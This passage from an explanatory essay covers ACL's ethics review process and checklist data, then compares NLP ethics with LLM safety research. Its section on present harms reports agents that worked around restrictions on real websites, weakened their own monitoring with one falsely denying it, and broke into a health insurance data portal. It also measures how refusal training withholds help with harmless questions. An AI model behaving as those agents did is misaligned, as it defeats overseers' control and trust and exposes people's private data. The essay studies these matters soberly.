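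The comparison with a faulty proof works well for undisclosed pay or careless handling of private data. It works less well when reviewers object to the task itself, because researchers disagree about which tasks are acceptable, as van Miltenburg's small survey found.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tie each objection to the ACL's code to limit personal and regional judgements. In their example of a bad review, the reviewer faults authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage. The reviewer could have asked whether they paid a local living wage. This partly addresses Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's concern about regional standards. The guidelines also define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Under that definition, the more common a harmful practice is, the less likely it is to count as a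 substantial issue.

### Review through ACL Rolling Review

The ACL created a standing Ethics Committee on 6 October 2021, with nine members from its three world regions. The committee's task was to keep guidelines consistent between conferences and to educate ACL members. It decided not to review papers itself, as it explained in ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022).

Most reviewing now takes place in ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which serves all the main ACL conferences. Reviewers or editors flag a paper that raises an ethical concern, the ethics chairs check whether the concern is serious, and if it is, an ethics reviewer examines the paper. About 4% of submissions get this full review. After review, authors can commit a paper and its reviews to a conference, whose programme chairs decide whether to accept it. Ethics review has grown considerably since 2021, and ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set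 a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers for ACL 2025.

ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe what happened to papers after one round of review. The ethics chairs found major issues in 27 papers and minor ones in 24, and recommended rejecting four more. Of the 26 papers with major issues that the chairs then followed, authors committed only seven to ACL 2024, which accepted three and rejected four. Authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, and the conference accepted 12.

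Authors were much less likely to go ahead after a severe ethics review. The review may have discouraged them, but the same papers may also have received worse technical reviews, and the report does not compare the two. It also does not establish whether the authors abandoned the work or took it to another conference.

The ethics chairs' own records cover more conferences:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
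|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

These rows are hard to compare because the chairs counted different things. EMNLP 2021 has more conditional acceptances than reviews. The table lists two rejections for EMNLP 2023, but according to a remark in the same row, no paper was ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. For ACL 2024, the "conditional acceptances" are all the papers with minor or major issues, and the four rejections are recommendations. Authors had committed only one of those four papers to the conference. The chair for EACL 2026 was unsure about the zero for conditional acceptances, since area chairs may have acted on the ethics reviews themselves. ACL 2021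 has zero rejections, but technical reviewers had already turned down several papers that the ethics committee would have rejected.

Despite these problems, it is fairly clear that ethics chairs ask for changes far more often than they reject papers. ACL 2025 had ten rejections, the most on record, but EACL 2026 had none, so the numbers do not establish a trend towards strictness.

### The Responsible NLP Checklist

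Only a small share of papers go through ethics review, but the Responsible NLP Checklist applies to every paper submitted through ARR. The programme chairs of NAACL 2022 introduced it, drawing on earlier checklists for reproducibility and responsible data use. In *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, they explain that they wanted flags to be more consistent and ethics to come up earlier in reviewing.

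Every author has to say whether their paper describes its limitations and discusses potential risks. Further questions cover datasets and software, computational experiments, human participants and the use of AI assistants. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They should point to the relevant section of the paper for a "yes" and explain a "no", but "not applicable" requires neither. The Ethics Committee contributed to the form, but it declines to offer an ethics checklist of its own because authors might think that ticking every box makes their research ethical. Larson had given a similar warning at the first EthNLP workshop.

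EMNLP 2025 published the checklists of its accepted papers, which let researchers test this worry. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 checklists, 1,809 from the main conference and the rest from Findings, a companion publication. In 53% of the main-conference checklists, the authors did not report discussing any risks.

Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work, but a "no" means only that the paper does not discuss risks, and its authors may still believe that there are some. The two researchers count 223 "no" answers, about 12% of the main-conference papers, so roughly 41% must have chosen "not applicable". That answer may be reasonable for a paper on the mathematics of parsing, for example, but it is harder to believe that it fits so many papers, and the form does not require any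 of them to explain it.

Jinnath and Zhao also judged 2,074 explanations for "no" answers across the whole checklist. They classed 44.9% as inadequate because they were blank or had ten words or fewer. They acknowledge that length is a weak test of quality. One of their own example explanations, that the authors used the artifacts under their original licence, has eight words and would be classed as inadequate. The 213 blank explanations, about 10% of the total, are better evidence of carelessness.

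In some checklists, authors contradict themselves, for instance by answering that they neither used nor created any datasets or software and then that they documented them. The paper's abstract gives the share of such checklists as 6%, but its main text gives 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers (15.5%) and 18.1% for Findings. The higher figures are probably correct, because they come with a count for each part of the form. Jinnath and Zhao recommend preventing these errors with software that disables the follow-up questions after a "no".

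The "yes" answers could be just as doubtful. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the cited sections answer the questions, but they noticed that some authors who said they discussed risks cited a passage on technical limitations. EMNLP published checklists only for accepted papers, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether reviewers penalized poor answers.

### What authors write about ethics

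Authors can say more in the optional ethics statements. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 of them from ACL 2021 by whether they mentioned benefits, harms and especially vulnerable people. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,580 statements from papers of 2022 and 2023. Over a third named no ethical concern. Of the 2023 statements, 67% contained a disclaimer, for example that the work raised no concerns or followed the ACL's code, while 40% listed concerns and 37% described something the authors had done about them.

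Ethics statements became more common between the two years, but their average length fell from 194 words to 143. The drop is consistent with the statements becoming a formality, although a harmless study may need only a short one.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people online, about 59% of whom were lay respondents, meaning ordinary users of language technology or people who did not use it. Respondents often mentioned bias, misuse and privacy, which were also common concerns in the papers. But about a quarter of the lay respondents worried about unemployment, which came up in only ten of the 1,580 statements. Lay respondents also feared dependence on the technology, a loss of human creativity, and systems that people could no longer control or shut down.

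The sample does not represent the public, and the survey did not record where people lived. The two groups also answered different questions, since authors each wrote about one paper and respondents about the technology as a whole. Few papers will put anyone out of work on their own. Still, the difference between the groups' answers points to a limit of reviewing ethics paper by paper, because harm that builds up from thousands of modest contributions may never appear as a concern in any of them.

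### What would have happened without review?

Testing whether ethics review changes research would require comparing research that went through it with similar research that did not. The ACL's records contain no such comparison group, because its main conferences introduced ethics review within about a year of one another.

Comparing papers from before and after ethics review began would not show whether it changed research either, because researchers were already changing their habits. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* found that mentions of institutional approval had been rising since 2016, well before any ACL conference had ethics chairs. The spread of large language models then gave authors new reasons to write about misuse and misinformation, whatever the conferences required.

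The same study makes a rough comparison with NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that began requiring broader impact statements in 2020. The share of NeurIPS papers mentioning ethics rose sharply, while mentions of institutional review boards rose only slightly. The study treats this as a sign that the ACL was moving in the right direction. The comparison is stronger evidence that authors write about ethics when a conference requires it than that they run their studies differently.

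These figures would miss some effects of ethics review. A researcher who reads the guidance may drop a plan to scrape a patients' forum, leaving no paper to flag, and the figures would then understate how much review changes research. Another may carry out the same plan and publish it somewhere without ethics review, in which case the figures would overstate the change.

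## How does the agenda relate to research on the safety of large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. LLM safety is research on preventing harmful behaviour by such models, from toxic output and misuse to loss of human oversight. Some of this research grew out of philosophers' worries about machines far more capable than people, which Hovy and Spruit thought exaggerated in 2016. Researchers in NLP ethics and LLM safety now study the same systems. The best-known contribution from NLP ethics is a critique of how large the models had become.

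### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) whether language models can be too big. Between 2019 and 2021, the largest models grew from a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.6 trillion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environment. It cites an estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person causes about five tonnes a year. That procedure is an extreme case because it included an automated search for a better network design. Training a basic version of BERT, a widely used Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's point about who is harmed does not depend on the exact figure. People in the Maldives and Sudan suffer from climate change, but nobody was building comparable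 models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender and colleagues next argue that more data does not mean more diverse data. The text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Developers then filter what they collect. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them about sex, and so lost text that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues advise developers to collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

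"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model. The model learns which words tend to follow which, and produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, because people assume that fluent language expresses what somebody meant to say. They may therefore trust text that is false and for which nobody is accountable. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues also doubted that higher scores on tests of language understanding brought the field closer to systems that understand language.

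This last part has held up least well. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, with a version that software can check. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Because software can check the proof, its validity can't be an illusion created by a reader finding meaning in fluent text. The parrot image is now a poor guide to what models can do, though one can still hold that a model has no communicative intent, since that depends on what one thinks meaning is.

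The warnings about data and trust have held up better. Occhini and colleagues' counts of models show that English still dominates. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model whose answers in Hausa described toxic local products as safe. More capable models do not remove this danger, and they may give users better reasons to trust an answer without checking it.

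### From four problems to 21 risks

Later that year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), a group based mostly at the AI company DeepMind, drew up a fuller list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They describe 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and automation, access and the environment. They mark each risk as observed or anticipated. Most of Hovy and Spruit's categories appear on the list, though some have changed.

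| Category in 2016 | Closest risks in 2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Worse performance for some groups; unequal access to benefits | Access now also depends on hardware, software and skills |
| Overgeneralization | Exclusionary norms; inference of private information | The 2016 concern was wrong guesses about people; correct guesses are now a risk too |
| Topic overexposure and underexposure | None | The list covers the operation of models, not researchers' choice of topics |
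| Dual use | Disinformation, fraud, malicious code, surveillance and censorship | Only intentional harm counts as malicious use |

Several of the 2021 risks have no counterpart in Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper. Hovy and Spruit had set privacy aside, and the tools they discussed mostly labelled or analysed text that people had written. A system that writes its own answers can give bad medical advice or repeat a private detail from its training data. Conversation adds further risks, because users who treat a chatbot as a person may rely on it too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The paper on voice assistants and sexual harassment at the 2018 EthNLP workshop had already begun to consider risks from conversation.

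Neither list covers systems that act on their own, for example by operating websites for a user. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. That was a sensible limit for a survey finished in the summer of 2021, but companies have since built systems that act on their own.

Safety researchers have used the list in their own work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from many earlier classifications, used it as the starting framework. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of questions for testing whether a model's safeguards work, has five of the six areas as its main headings and omits the one on automation, access and the environment. A test that examines one answer at a time could hardly measure lost jobs or energy use, and ethics review is limited in the same way because it examines one paper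 at a time.

### Exclusion inside safety research

The two fields overlap most clearly on exclusion, because safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. For 2020 it found six papers on English alone and one that covered another language. For 2024 the numbers were 118 and 35.

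Yong and colleagues describe a growing gap, and the difference between the number of papers on English alone and the number that looked beyond English did rise, from 5 to 83. The share that looked beyond English also rose, from one in seven to 23%, although seven papers are too few to establish a trend. Of the papers on English alone, 50.6% still didn't name the language, seven years after Bender and Friedman had asked authors to do so.

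Safety training in one language does not reliably protect users of other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama models with 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in the six languages with the most data and 18.5% in the other six. The rates for a model about nine times as large were 1.6% and 4.4%.

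Krasnodębska and colleagues then took copies of both models without working safeguards and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. In the six languages with less data, it gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. But the smaller model did worse after training in all 12 languages, with harmful answers to 6.0% of requests, compared with 3.3% after English-only training. The training and test requests came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller with other kinds of requests.

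Safety training can also make a model less useful, and Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured whether this affects speakers of different languages equally. They compared four open models with copies in which the refusal mechanism had been disabled. Each model and its copy answered 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). The questions were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model judged which answer was more helpful, and the researchers measured the loss of usefulness by how often the judge preferred the altered copy's answer.

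For Google's Gemma-3, the cost was on average 19.3 percentage points higher in the other five languages than in English. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was 10.9 points higher. Llama-3.3 differed by only 0.6 points, and for the newer Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower than in English. The paper's abstract says that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but only two of the four models clearly fit. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safeguards often failing in other languages, which gives non-English users fuller answers but less protection.

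The finding for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 is fairly solid. Answer length explained part of the difference, but when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the difference was still 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese mostly agreed with the automated judge. Yoon and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model with and without English safety data. The cost was again higher in English, so this experiment supports their method but does not reproduce the penalty for other languages.

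All of these tests require someone to write questions in the language being tested. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions, and that tests translated from English miss harms rooted in local culture.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Both fields could work together on language coverage, but some researchers in each question whether the other's work deserves the resources it gets. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe each side's complaint in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

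Many ethics researchers object that concern about extreme future risks diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms. Present harms have identifiable victims, and researchers can check whether a remedy works, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction in the same way. If a small chance of an enormous disaster outweighs everything else, the people harmed today have to wait until a danger that may not exist has passed.

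This argument is weakened by incidents that AI companies disclosed in October 2026 involving agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. By the middle of the month OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. ABC News then described, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their behaviour. One of the agents falsely denied doing so.

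Evading oversight was once an example of a future risk, but it now happens. It can also cause harms that ethics researchers have long studied. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health insurance data portal in June 2026, and that the government was not told until September. Research on controlling agents therefore protects people and their privacy now.

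But the incidents were small. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI said that the monitoring cases might reflect harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation for them. The incidents are evidence that agents ignore limits, but not that an agent could cause a catastrophe. The objection still has some force against work that only a remote scenario could justify.

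It also assumes that the two kinds of research compete for the same resources. Among the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller examined, 2,874 dealt only with safety and 2,959 only with ethics, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. These counts do not measure funding.

Safety researchers and engineers complain in turn that ethics research often makes demands too vague to build into a system. A developer can lower an error rate or add a filter, but an instruction to make a model "just" or "inclusive" does not specify what to change or how to tell whether the change worked. Some of the literature invites this criticism, such as Blodgett and colleagues' demand that a technique help to dismantle racial hierarchies.

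Other ethics research is specific. Tatman counted caption errors by dialect, Bender and Friedman specified what a data statement should contain, and Yoon and colleagues answered a question about fairness with a percentage. Some demands are not meant for the developer. Leins and colleagues questioned whether anyone should build software that predicts prison terms, and no change to the model could satisfy that objection. Safety researchers also work with imprecise terms, since "aligned with human values" is no more precise than "just" until somebody decides which values and whose.

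### How deep is the split?

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, many NLP researchers took both kinds of concern seriously. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had written at least two ACL papers in the previous three years. Large majorities thought that NLP had done more good than harm and would continue to. A narrow majority agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, should be a significant priority for the field. A substantial minority thought that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

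The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members. The survey is also four years old, so it is evidence of what the field thought then. Even so, some people in the field were clearly concerned about catastrophe, not just the ill-informed public that Hovy and Spruit had in mind.

Roytburg and Miller see a much sharper division in collaboration. They mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve machine learning, NLP and specialist conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics.

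Roytburg and Miller sorted papers into safety and ethics camps by keyword, using 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They assigned a paper to a camp if it matched terms from only that camp's list, and 9.5% of papers matched both lists. "Dual-use AI" is a safety term, while "social bias" and "hate speech" are ethics terms. Under this scheme, Hovy and Spruit's 2016 agenda belongs to both camps.

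Each author's label comes from the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together will tend to get the same label, whatever their reasons for working together. Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, but shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from shared papers. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 83.1% reflects a preference for collaborators from one's own camp.

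Roytburg and Miller's data also include many people who have worked on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors when calculating the 83.1%. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These figures produce 83.1% overall if everyone belongs to one of two camps, which suggests that they assigned authors with mixed records to the closer camp. If so, some of the collaborations counted as within one camp were between people who work in both. However, the 51% probably overstates how many authors have seriously engaged with both subjects, since a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed.

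The distances between authors also suggest a weaker divide. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of up to five collaborations. The share was 23.6% within safety, 16.9% across the divide and 15.0% within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be linked to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to be scattered among many small groups, which accounts for part of the apparent distance between the fields.

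They also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. The figure was 52.9% when the camp labels were randomly shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists misuse and treats groups fairly. Yoon and colleagues come close to such a test by measuring how much safety training protects speakers of each language and how much useful help it takes away from them.
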